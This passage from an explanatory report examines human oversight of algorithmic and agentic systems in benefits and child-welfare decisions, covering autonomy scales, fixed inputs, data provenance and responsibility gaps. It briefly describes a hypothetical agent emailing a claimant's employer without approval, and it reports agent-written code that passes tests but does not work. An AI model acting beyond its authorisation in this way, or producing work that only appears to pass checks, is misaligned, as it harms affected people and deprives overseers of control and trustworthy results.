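Both scales suit a system that turns an input into an output. An agent may take 30 steps on one claim before it reports anything, and newer scales for agents focus on the user's role during the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It uses "autonomy" to mean the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, so its scale corresponds to the level of automation. A high grade on this scale does not show whether anyone can trace the output.

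An agent asked to study the economic impact of generative AI in the United States can work at five levels of autonomy with the same model and tools. At level 1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit, the two divide the work, and the user can take over at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user about preferences. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may be unable to take over or edit its work directly. At level 4 the user's role is to approve. At level 5 the user can only monitor, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). That framework uses the same levels to grade agents that organisations build for themselves, and it requires stricter controls at higher levels.

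An assessor who uses this scale has to check whether the user is a person, because Feng and colleagues define the user as the person or AI system that makes the initial request. A level 4 agent could therefore have another AI system as its approver, without any person approving its actions.

A single level can also misdescribe a long task. Suppose the benefits agent must get an official's approval before it suspends a payment. The task would be rated level 2 on Simmler and Frischknecht's automation scale. During its 30 steps, however, the agent emails the claimant's employer to confirm her wages. The official reads the report, finds nothing wrong with the claim and rejects the suspension. The employer now knows that the claimant is under investigation, and the official's decision cannot undo that. Sending the email was level 4 or 5, depending on whether any official was told about it.

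*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a model's output from the agent's decision and the action that follows. It also divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Simmler and Frischknecht's scales omit this authority, so an agent that can only read public registers may receive the same grade for technical autonomy as one that can also stop payments, although the second can do far more harm. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish agency, by which they mean the capacity to act intentionally, from autonomy. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but asks its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

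Evidence of how people oversee agents is still limited. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents at least weekly. They found four forms of oversight: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning the work with it, watching it in progress and reviewing the results afterwards. The older automation scales cover approval, veto and notification, which all concern an action the system has already selected. They don't cover restricting the agent in advance to prevent a bad action.

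Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that users of agents have to assess the agents' actions as well as their outputs. An agent can produce a correct result in an unacceptable way. The developers found code written by agents difficult to review, and some took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Other researchers have found code that passes its tests but does not work. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

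Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and most had years of programming experience. The interviews don't measure how common these habits are. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the difficulties to be worse for people who know less about the technology. An official reviewing an agent's report on a benefit claim probably has a harder task than the developers, because the official has no tests to run on a claimant's circumstances.

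*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and measures, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test how well an agent performs tasks. Many evaluations of agents therefore do not measure independence. The review describes one scale that runs from a system that can conduct a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight. An agent could move up such a scale by learning to do more tasks, even if a person still approved each one.

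*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a large company's framework for its own agents, uses two five-level scales. Reviewers rate an agent's capability on one and set the autonomy the company allows it on the other. They consider capability when setting autonomy, but it does not determine the level. An agency that buys a more capable model can therefore keep the same approval rules, and a supplier's benchmark results do not show who controls the decision.

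### Lowering the grade

An agency can reduce technical autonomy by changing how the system works, and reduce the level of automation by changing who has to act.

Freezing a model between reviews stops it from learning in use. Its errors then persist until the next review, so the operator can rely on experience to anticipate them. If a frozen system also gives repeatable results and has no access to new data, its technical autonomy drops from level 4 to level 2. However, the model falls out of date as claimants' circumstances change, so the agency has to schedule reviews and grade each new version. If a supplier owns the model, the contract needs to prevent the supplier from replacing it without notice. Recording the version number with every output lets an official or a court establish which model produced it.

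Removing a random element, or saving the random values so that staff can repeat a run, makes results easier to check. An approved list of registers stops an agent from choosing its own sources, although a list that is too short can exclude the information that would have cleared the claimant. Replacing an opaque model with a checklist lowers technical autonomy to level 1 but may reduce accuracy, which the agency would have to measure.

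Requiring approval lowers the level of automation but does not change the system's technical autonomy. Feng and colleagues point out that even a highly capable agent has little autonomy, in their sense, if it must consult its user before each action. But an official who approves an opaque output still cannot trace how the system produced it, and the amount of work can make approval meaningless. If an agent takes 30 steps on each of 1,000 claims, officials must review 30,000 steps, which takes about 167 hours at 20 seconds each. If only two steps per claim affect anyone outside the agency, such as contacting an employer and suspending a payment, the agency could require approval for those alone. Officials could then spend five minutes on each in the same 167 hours.

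The level may not reflect a real improvement. When the agency switches off the agent's notes, the agent stops learning but no longer fits any level. Recording the four answers separately avoids this problem because it shows which property changed.

### Reporting autonomy beside the other two factors

A search found no published scale that grades technical autonomy, fixed inputs and dispersed data sources together, so an assessor has to report them side by side. The record for the agency's three tools might look like this.

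| | Checklist | Frozen score | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Opaque | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unpredictable | No | No | Yes |
| Learns | No | No | Yes |
| Open | No | No | Yes |
| Inputs | Three set questions | 200 set items | A claim number, plus whatever the agent finds |
| Data sources | The agency and the tax office | Five public bodies | Registers and websites that differ from case to case |

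A single total for all the factors would be misleading, because a change that improves one factor can worsen another. Suppose an assessor scored technical autonomy and fixed inputs from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning the greatest distance from human control. The checklist might score 1 for autonomy and 5 for fixed inputs, while the agent might score 5 for autonomy and 1 for fixed inputs. Both would total 6, but an official using the checklist needs a way to add missing facts, while one using the agent needs a record of what it read.

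## Checking what fixed inputs leave out

An official who uses the agency's points checklist answers three questions and has nowhere to write anything else. Data entry is static when designers fix a system's inputs, which they can do in three ways. They choose the fields, so the checklist has a place for a change of address but none for a stay in hospital. They choose the answers that each field accepts, so a claimant who works only some weeks has to count as either employed or unemployed. They may also let an entry stand until somebody replaces it, so an income entered in March still counts in October.

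A field can also miss something important while seeming to cover it. An annual income figure does not show when the person earned the money, and Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong by spreading such figures evenly over the year.

Static data entry differs from static risk factors, which are facts about a person that cannot change, such as age at first offence. Those need to be entered only once. Static entry does harm when it treats changeable facts, such as income or household members, as permanent. It also differs from freezing a model after training. A frozen model weighs facts the same way every time, but it can receive new facts every day. Conversely, the checklist whose point values change each month learns from experience, but its three questions stay the same.

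The California Family Risk Assessment, a form for estimating the risk that a child will suffer abuse or neglect, uses fixed inputs. According to *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems*, it has ten items on future abuse and ten on future neglect. The worker picks from set answers, adds up each scale and compares the totals with cut-off scores. The Dutch version changed the item "prior investigations" to "prior interventions, investigations, reports". A family that had accepted help but never faced an investigation could therefore get a different answer on the two versions. A worker filling in the form for one family cannot make such a change, which is up to whoever adapts the form.

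### Why a predictable system can be hard to correct

Simmler and Frischknecht treat limited, predefined input as a sign of low technical autonomy, which counts in favour of human control. Such limits make a score easier to check, but they also prevent the official from entering other facts that matter in a particular case. If the score is wrong because such a fact is missing, the official's only honest remedy is to override it.

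*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) describes this as inflexibility at the moment of decision. A system may fit very complicated data, and developers can retrain it after they discover a mistake, but it cannot revise its criteria when an unfamiliar case arrives.

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its checklist with ten yes-or-no questions. Each question doubles the number of possible sets of answers, so the form can describe at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of claim. With 50,000 claimants, an average of about 49 people give each set of answers, and everyone who gives the same answers gets the same score.

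One official knows that the claimant spent the spring in hospital, which is why she missed two appointments and reported her new address late. The form has no question about illness, so this fact is not among the ten used to calculate her score, and the score is the same as if she had done both while well.

The error can be large even if the score is right on average. Suppose 100 people gave the same ten answers as this claimant, and the agency had overpaid 30 of them. Twenty of the 100 had been in hospital, and only one of those 20 was overpaid. A score based on the ten answers would be 30 per cent for everyone, but the true rate is 5 per cent among people who had been in hospital and about 36 per cent among the others. No algorithm can separate the two groups using only these answers, because everyone gave the same ones.

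Adding questions helps only if one of them covers the missing fact. The frozen score with 200 inputs can distinguish far more claimants than the form can, but it would produce the same error if none of those inputs recorded hospital treatment.

*Man and machine* (2026), which examines AI in judicial decisions, uses the term "unobservables" for facts that a judge can see and an algorithm cannot. They are one explanation for why people still use human judgement in areas where simple formulas have beaten experts since at least the 1950s. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that, besides asking whether people or algorithms are more accurate on average, an organisation should ask whether human judgement can improve on the best algorithm it could realistically use. In the example, the formula might be more accurate than the official across all 50,000 claims,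 but the official could still improve its results in the hospital cases.

### Overriding, bending the answers or giving up

The official can override the score and record the reason. This leaves the answers accurate and lets the agency see that someone disagreed, but it may require a supervisor's approval or more time than the official has.

The official may find it quicker to enter a false answer, such as "no" for the late change of address, to bring the score below the threshold. The claimant gets the right result, but her file then contains a false statement. The next official will take it as fact, and a developer who trains a new model on the agency's files will include it in the training data. The agency's statistics will also record that the official agreed with the system, when the official disagreed and worked around it.

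Pääkkönen and colleagues use the work of the sociologist Michel Crozier to explain why discretion moves to places like this. Crozier studied a French industrial monopoly with rigid rules for almost everything. Machines still broke down unpredictably, so the maintenance workers who knew how to repair them gained considerable power over the factories. Data entry is a similar gap in a scoring system. The rules fix how many points an answer is worth, but a person still has to decide whether someone who sleeps at her sister's home three nights a week has changed her address.

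The official may also give up and let the score stand. Lack of time can contribute to this as much as the form does. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), based on research at a child welfare agency, argues that understanding how staff use algorithms requires taking account of organisational pressure, deadlines and scarce resources.

Overriding a system helps only if the operator has relevant information that the system lacks and uses it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. All of these judges could learn things about a defendant that the algorithm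 had no record of, so access to more information did not by itself produce better decisions.

### When the inputs were wrong in Allegheny County

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did when a software fault caused some scores to be based on bad data. The staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to "screen in", meaning send for investigation.

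In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each referral a score from 1 to 20. For every child involved, it uses records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health to estimate the probability that the authorities will remove the child from home and the probability that someone will report the child again. Staff see the highest resulting score. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the referral a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

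After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared staff decisions with both the displayed and the corrected ones. They left out families already under investigation and calls that the law required the county to investigate. Their data, from January 2015 to December 2017, covered 11,802 referrals and 27,575 records of individual children.

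Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of referrals both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. After its introduction, they investigated 71 per cent of the referrals that a correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, up from 58 per cent.

Staff also noticed when the displayed score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. For referrals that should have carried the mandatory label, the investigation rate hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Later decisions supported these choices. Among investigated families in the 11 to 15 range, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to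 15 per cent of the others.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all referrals that the tool labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake, although some of the investigations in the second group may have been justified on other grounds. Below the highest range of scores, the researchers found no clear sign that staff discounted scores that were too high. A recalculated score is also only an estimate, so a decision that matched it was not necessarily right for the child.

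De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff could correct for the errors mainly because they had other information. Staff had the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct family history when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately because they were analysing past decisions. They ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

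This test mainly concerned wrong entries in existing fields, not missing fields. The staff corrected their decisions but did not change the scores. An official who sees only the score will not see that an entry is wrong or missing.

### Operators who know more than the model

Researchers have since run experiments with operators who have information the model lacks. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with child protection teams in an American county. For a random subset of 4,681 reported families, the teams could consult a score predicting whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The model used past child welfare records, which the teams could already read. The teams also had the current allegation and could discuss what had changed in the family.

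Children in the group for which teams could see the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated about the same number of families as before. The teams did not simply follow the score. Judging by notes from their meetings, it seems to have directed their attention to information the model did not use, such as family structure and recent changes. The benefits were concentrated in the more complex referrals. Grimon and Mills note that the workers knew what went into the score, so they could tell what it left out.

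They estimate from a simulation that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They used a simulation because letting the algorithm decide real cases was neither legal nor practical. The trial itself is strong evidence that giving these teams the score helped children, but weaker evidence of how much the teams' extra information contributed.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at that contribution. Georgia State University used an early-warning system to help advisers identify students at risk of dropping out. The researchers analysed records from the advising programme's 520 students, whose five advisers held 5,269 meetings. After each meeting, the adviser chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as sending the student to an instructor or correcting a timetable, and could add a comment.

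The researchers tested whether an intervention was still related to a student's later results after they accounted for the data available to an algorithm. If it was, the adviser might have been acting on information the algorithm lacked. This was true of five types of intervention, and the researchers estimate that advisers plausibly used such information to target two out of three of their interventions. The 1,888 comments mention money problems, career goals and personal circumstances. Schechtman and colleagues show that a relationship of this kind is necessary for expertise but does not prove it, so the evidence is suggestive. Georgia State was the only one of 11 institutions in the wider trial where the programme had significant positive effects.

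Operators who have the full file may hardly react to a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American college, with a sample of 19,545. Admissions officers read each application beside a score from one of two equally good models, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely. This protected the officers' decisions from arbitrary differences between the models, but the experiment does not show that their own judgements were better.

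### Describing what the operator knows and can change

To compare cases like these, an assessor needs a way to record who has which information. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) develops eight dimensions for describing how clinicians and algorithms make decisions together. The table uses the three dimensions that concern information to describe the ten-question form.

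| Dimension | Question for the assessor | Possible answers | The benefits official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational proximity | How easily can the operator get more information about the case? | Proximate or remote | Proximate, if there is time to telephone the claimant |
| Informational overlap | How much information do the operator and the system share? | None, some or all of it | Some: both have the ten answers, but only the official knows about the hospital stay |
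| Input influence | Can the operator affect what goes into the system? | Intentionally, unintentionally or not at all | Intentionally, but only by choosing among set answers |

Proximity does not depend on physical distance. A doctor beside a patient may be unable to see the test results, while a colleague in another city can open the whole record. Influence can also be accidental. Wilson and colleagues describe software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software also analyses the dispatcher's questions, although its designers did not intend this.

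They surveyed 70 studies of systems in realistic clinical settings. By their counts, the clinician operating the system could easily get more information in 57 and had no influence over the system's inputs in 61. In at least 48 of the studies, therefore, the clinician could find out more about the patient but could not enter it into the system. The survey was not systematic and covered only medicine, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

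Sometimes the system has information that the operator lacks. *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, which uses Danish records, compares the data available to caseworkers with a larger set that adds health, school performance and the parents' income and education. A caseworker who received a score based on the larger set could not check it against the smaller one. The assessor should therefore list separately the facts that only the operator can see and those that only the system uses.

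### The case for limiting inputs

Set fields have advantages. Two officials who enter the same facts get the same score, and an auditor can compare thousands of cases because every file has the same fields. An official who dislikes a claimant also has nowhere to enter a vague suspicion.

Research on bail supports the concern about prejudice. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared defendants with identical risk scores. When the algorithm recommended leniency, the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants grew, because decision-makers differed in how far they followed the recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that an earlier version of this research found two causes. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. The unequal treatment arose from human discretion,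 which is also what would let the official use their knowledge of the hospital stay.

Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, accept that software can treat similar cases more uniformly, but warn that biased software treats them uniformly badly. They call the bias of individual decision-makers "retail bias" and that of a shared system "wholesale bias". In their example, a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows handles 12 cases a day for 250 days a year, which exposes 3,000 people to the bias. Software with the same bias, used in 30 offices with ten caseworkers each, would affect up to 900,000 people a year. If every office has to use the software, people cannot avoid its bias by seeing a different caseworker, as they otherwise might.

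The comparison is an illustration and somewhat favours human decisions, since the other 299 caseworkers probably have their own biases. Those biases would differ from person to person, while the software's would always work against the same people. But a single repair can remove the software's bias everywhere.

The same calculation applies when a form leaves out a question. If hospital treatment matters in 1 per cent of cases, one caseworker who ignores it misjudges 30 people a year, while a form that omits it results in the wrong score for 9,000 people. Limiting the inputs is therefore easiest to defend when operators can correct exceptional cases and the agency checks those corrections for prejudice.

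### Remedies

A free-text box lets the official explain what the form could not record. The explanation does not change the score, so the official also needs the authority to override the score. Someone then has to read the explanations. If officials override 400 scores in a year and mention hospital treatment in 60 of the explanations, the agency has good reason to add a question about it, and developers can test whether the answer improves the predictions.

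Free text also creates a privacy risk. *Ensuring Privacy and Confidentiality in Social Work Through Intentional Omissions of Information*, a small study of social workers in Germany, found that they sometimes leave sensitive facts out of the record to protect their clients. An agency could let officials write "confidential health reason" and give the details to a supervisor in person.

Newer systems might collect explanations by conversation. *Agentic AI for Child Welfare Intake and Early Risk Identification* proposes software that asks the person making a report for more details and saves the original account with the finished record. The software checks whether required information is missing, so it could still fail to ask about something its designers did not think to require. If the person mentioned it anyway, a caseworker could find it in the saved account.

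Officials also need to be able to correct wrong entries. The screen should show each value behind the score, its source and its date. When an official changes a value, the system should recalculate the score and keep the old value, the new one and the evidence for the change. A second person can check a sample of changes that brought a score below the threshold, which makes it harder to manipulate answers unnoticed. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, displaying the inputs might have helped staff in Allegheny County spot the fault sooner, or it might have led them to trust the summary and stop reading the original records. Officials should therefore keep access to those records.

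Affected people can ask for corrections too, but only if the agency keeps the data. Adensamer and Klausner give the example of the EU's Entry/Exit System, which checks the fingerprints of travellers from outside the EU. EU law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. But the system's rules do not provide for storing the result of a fingerprint check, so a wrongly matched traveller has no stored result to correct. Not storing the result protects privacy but removes the usual way to challenge a mistake.

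Entries that can go out of date need an expiry date. The agency might accept an income figure for three months and an address for a year, while a date of birth would never expire. When an entry expires, the system should withhold the score until someone confirms or replaces the entry, rather than fill the gap with a zero. In Allegheny County, the faulty queries entered a zero when a search failed, so a family whose search had failed looked the same as a family with no history.

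## Tracing data that many people supplied

A complete file can still mislead the official if someone elsewhere recorded a fact wrongly. The benefits agency's frozen score uses 200 items from five public bodies. Suppose one item is a missed appointment at a job centre. Neither the official who receives the score nor the person who sent the data to the agency was there.

If a colleague had made the entry, the official could ask that colleague whether the claimant had phoned ahead. But a clerk at the job centre made it, and the transferred data does not include the clerk's name. The clerk may also have left.

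The official does not know what rule the clerk followed when recording the data either. One job centre may count an appointment as missed when the claimant is ten minutes late, and another only when the claimant stays away and gives no reason within a week. Both send the agency the same code, so it means different things in the two files even though neither clerk has made a mistake.

An official who sees only the final score may suspect an error but cannot tell which source it came from. A score of 84 might be too high because of a missed appointment, an old address from the housing office, or an income figure that the tax office attached to the wrong person.

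### How errors add up

Suppose a file joins 20 records, each from a different source and each with a 98 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, so that an error in one record doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. About a third of such files therefore contain at least one error, even though each source is rarely wrong. About 27 per cent contain exactly one error and 6 per cent contain more.

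The chance that a file is fully correct falls quickly as the number of records grows, to 36 per cent for 50 records and less than 2 per cent for 200. For 95 per cent of 20-record files to be free of errors, each source would have to be right about 99.7 per cent of the time.

Many errors are harmless. A misspelt street name, for example, may not change the score. The chance of a correct decision may therefore be higher than the 67 per cent chance that the whole file is correct. But the official has to find an error before judging whether it matters. If one of the 20 records is wrong and the official has time to check five at random, the chance of finding the error is one in four.

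### Errors with a common cause

Errors are often not independent. Clerks in different offices may repeat the same error because they follow the same manual or copy from the same register. Software may also link the claimant's name and date of birth to a personal number, then retrieve all 20 records under that number. If that link is wrong, all 20 records belong to someone else.

The table compares two sets of 50,000 files. In the first, each record has its own 2 per cent chance of error. In the second, the only errors come from an identity match that fails 2 per cent of the time.

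| | Independent errors | One shared identity match |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong records in total | About 20,000 | About 20,000 |
| Files with at least one wrong record | About 16,600 | About 1,000 |
| Wrong records in an affected file | Usually one | All 20 |
| What the official sees | One wrong entry among 19 correct ones | A consistent file about the wrong person |

With the shared match, 98 per cent of files are fully correct rather than 67 per cent, but the other 1,000 claimants have nothing correct in their files. The official has little reason to notice these errors because the records agree with one another.

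Shared recording habits have a similar effect. Suppose every job centre marks claimants as uncooperative if they do not answer a letter, even one sent to an old address, and the housing and debt offices then import that mark. An official who compares the three records finds that they agree and becomes more confident in the mistake. Because the mistake repeatedly affects people who move often, it does not average out across claimants, and a model trained on these files may treat moving house as a warning sign. Crime records can have the same weakness because they depend partly on where the police patrol.

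### When a second source helps

Adding sources does not always reduce control. The 20 records in the first calculation describe different facts, so each adds another chance of error. When several records describe the same fact, however, people can compare them and find an error they would miss in a single record.

If the agency's only source for addresses is right 98 per cent of the time, 1,000 of the 50,000 addresses are wrong, and officials cannot tell from the files which ones. If the agency adds a second, independent source that is equally reliable, the two will disagree in about 1,960 cases, and an official can ask those claimants where they live. This reveals about 980 of the first source's 1,000 errors. In the other 20 or so, both sources are wrong.

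The benefit disappears if the second office copies its addresses from the first, because it then repeats all 1,000 errors. It also disappears if the software discards the older address before the official opens the file.

*The Responsibilities of Agents* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) discusses a Wisconsin case that involves a similar idea. A judge sentenced the defendant, Loomis, after referring to his scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court accepted this because the judge had explained that other, independent factors supported the scores. One of those factors was Loomis's conduct during earlier supervision. Whether such a factor is independent depends on what goes into the score. If a score already reflects a person's record, a judge who cites the record to support the score counts some of the evidence twice.

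### Many hands and unassigned responsibility

A claimant harmed by a wrong score needs to know who is responsible for it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result.

Thompson considers two simple answers inadequate. Blaming only individuals either punishes people who could not have prevented the harm or allows a leader to "take responsibility" without facing consequences. Blaming only the organisation either treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all.

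He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If it excused one clerk, it would excuse every clerk, and nobody would be responsible. He recommends describing the outcome more precisely. At the benefits agency, it may be impossible to identify who caused a wrong fraud score but possible to identify who left out the usual check on an identity match. This approach has limits, because a small lapse can contribute to far more harm than one person could fairly be blamed for.

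The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restate the four levels at which she found it:

1. Companies develop software without making anyone responsible for all the decisions.
2. Different groups of engineers write different parts, and some parts come from outside the company.
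3. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable.
4. When a machine fails, it can be hard to tell whether the code, the hardware or the connection between them was at fault.

Machine learning adds more people to this chain. Those who select a dataset may pass it to others who choose and train the model, and a bias in the data can grow along the way. Many developers also start from a model that another company trained, and many people contributed to that model too. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing the resulting harm as a solvable technical problem.

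They add that people may treat errors in statistical systems as inevitable, so nobody takes responsibility for them. A data supplier whose records are 98 per cent correct could likewise dismiss any wrong entry as one of the expected 2 per cent.

*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a related problem inside organisations, the responsibility vacuum. It arises when an organisation introduces a system without clearly assigning responsibility for some part of it, for example when nobody at the agency has the job of dealing with errors in imported data. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which a group is responsible but nobody can divide the responsibility among its members, as when the job centre, the housing office and the software supplier all contributed to a wrong score. The vacuum is easier to prevent, because the agency can assign the job before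 it starts using the system.

Giving the job to a caseworker may not be enough. Adensamer and colleagues point out that the caseworker may be neither trained to question a complicated system nor allowed to change it or its data.

### Mapping responsibility with Vera

Adensamer and colleagues worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, to write guidelines and build a prototype online tool, Vera, for finding such gaps. The guidelines cover seven areas: deciding whether to introduce the system, fitting it into existing procedures, developing it, using it, securing it, managing its data and evaluating it. Adensamer and colleagues advise organisations to work out who is responsible for what before and after the system arrives, and to set up complaint channels so that staff find and correct errors quickly.

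Vera turns this advice into five blocks of questions:

1. Who is involved with the system? The names become the possible answers to later questions, together with "nobody".
2. Who carries out the work in each of the seven areas?
3. Who has to solve the problem and bear the consequences if the system misses its targets, fits badly into the organisation's procedures, gives rise to data protection complaints or suffers a security breach, or if staff use it incorrectly?
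4. Who can stop the system, change how staff use it, correct entries in the database and introduce security measures?
5. Which of these people have a way to communicate with each other and make complaints?

The tool compares the answers and lists possible problems in six sections: tasks that nobody performs, evaluators who have other duties, people accountable for an area in which they have no task, problems that nobody is accountable for, people accountable for something they cannot change, and missing channels of communication.

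Suppose the benefits agency makes caseworkers responsible for data protection complaints. The IT department manages the data and evaluates the system, and only it can correct entries. Vera should question whether the evaluation is independent, because the IT department would be judging its own data management. Vera should also flag that caseworkers answer for complaints about entries they cannot correct. If they have no formal way to report a wrong entry to the IT department, that is another gap.

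An agency with dispersed data sources needs to extend the questions. Vera asks who can correct entries in the database, but the agency's IT department can correct only its own copy of the job centre's data, so the agency should answer that question separately for each source. It should also add a question about who bears the consequences of inaccurate data, because the third block covers this only indirectly, through complaints and security breaches.

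Adensamer and colleagues planned to test the guidelines and the tool in case studies, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented this, so they discussed both with researchers and with representatives of Austrian employees and employers instead. The discussions could show whether the questions make sense to people who know workplaces, but not whether organisations that use Vera correct more errors. The tool assumes a hierarchy and some division of labour, so it suits a benefits agency better than a very small organisation.

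### Hiding behind the system

A responsibility vacuum can arise through neglect, but an organisation may also benefit from leaving its part in a decision unclear. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this "agency laundering", by analogy with money laundering, which hides illegal money by mixing it with lawful income. In their example, a university department head wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so. To avoid colleagues' anger, the head appoints a committee of people who already agree, then tells anyone who complains that the committee made the decision.

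Their definition has five conditions, which apply to an organisation that uses software as follows:

1. The organisation is morally responsible for some area, such as decisions on benefits.
2. It ensures that the software is part of the cause of what happens there.
3. It attributes morally relevant qualities to the software, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far the organisation itself caused the results.
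5. As a result, it does not adequately account for events for which it is responsible.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department had appointed the committee out of a commitment to democratic decisions, they would only have to explain that choice.

Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to Houston's school district, which used a program called EVAAS to score teachers from their pupils' test results and dismissed some teachers because of their scores. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, which is different from a teacher's contribution to that progress. The American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test results. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district gave the dismissed teachers a faulty explanation.

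The Houston scores were also very hard to correct. Each score depended on the others, so if a teacher discovered a wrong test result, the district could fix that teacher's score only by recalculating all the scores, which was complex and expensive.

People, like software, can draw attention away from the managers who chose the data. If the benefits agency assures a claimant that an official checked the score, but the official had no way to examine the 200 items behind it, the assurance draws attention to the official instead.

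Rubel and colleagues leave open whether an organisation can launder its agency unintentionally. Without settling that question, an assessor can ask the organisation why it chose each source and why it considers the data reliable. If the organisation answers only that the system selected the claimant, it has not explained its own choices.

### How affected people judge the origin of data

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied what matters to people affected by algorithmic decisions. They first interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists about a system that Amsterdam had proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. Three features stood out in the interviews: whether a person took part in the decision, whether the software applied rules or calculated a probability, and where the input data came from.

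Nine of the 21 considered where the data came from when judging the decision-maker's integrity. One questioned whether the city should reuse camera footage for a new purpose. Another wanted a person to check the results because databases can be out of date.

The researchers then tested the three features in an online survey of 223 people. Each participant read one of eight versions of the scenario, in which the data came either from a public registry or from doorbell and street cameras. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability and benevolence higher when a civil servant made the final decision with the software's help than when the software decided alone. The data's origin by itself had no significant effect on perceived integrity.

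A further analysis suggested that the data's origin might matter in combination with the type of model. Yurrita and colleagues take this to mean that clear rules do not reassure people when the data invades their privacy. They had not planned this analysis, and the result (p = 0.04) would not have met the threshold of 0.007 they set for their planned tests, so it needs confirmation.

The survey compared public data with intrusive data and did not test whether the number of people who recorded the data matters. It also measured how fair and trustworthy people considered the process, so it cannot establish whether officials make better decisions when they know where data came from. The interviews are more useful for understanding systems that many people contribute to. Most interviewees thought of human intervention as someone correcting the software's errors at the end, and only three wanted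 to know about people's involvement in the training data or the system's development. Yurrita and colleagues argue that human intervention should also include those earlier contributions.

### Provenance records, data owners and corrections

A provenance record shows who recorded a piece of data and when, which rule they followed, whether it is an original or a copy, and who has changed it since. The agency's record for one claimant might include these entries.

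| Entry | Recorded by | Recording rule | Original or copy | Data owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointment, 4 March | Job centre clerk | More than ten minutes late | Original | Job centre records manager |
| Uncooperative, 11 March | Job centre clerk | No reply to a letter within seven days | Original | Job centre records manager |
| Uncooperative, 18 March | Debt office software | Weekly import from the job centre | Copy | Debt office data manager |
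| Change of address, 20 March | Housing office clerk | Signed tenancy agreement | Original | Housing office records manager |

The official can see from this record that the debt office's entry adds no new evidence. The tenancy agreement also suggests a reason to check where the job centre sent its letter.

Agencies should collect this information when they receive the data, because it is hard to reconstruct later. Cooper and colleagues note that data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, make its origin particularly hard to trace.

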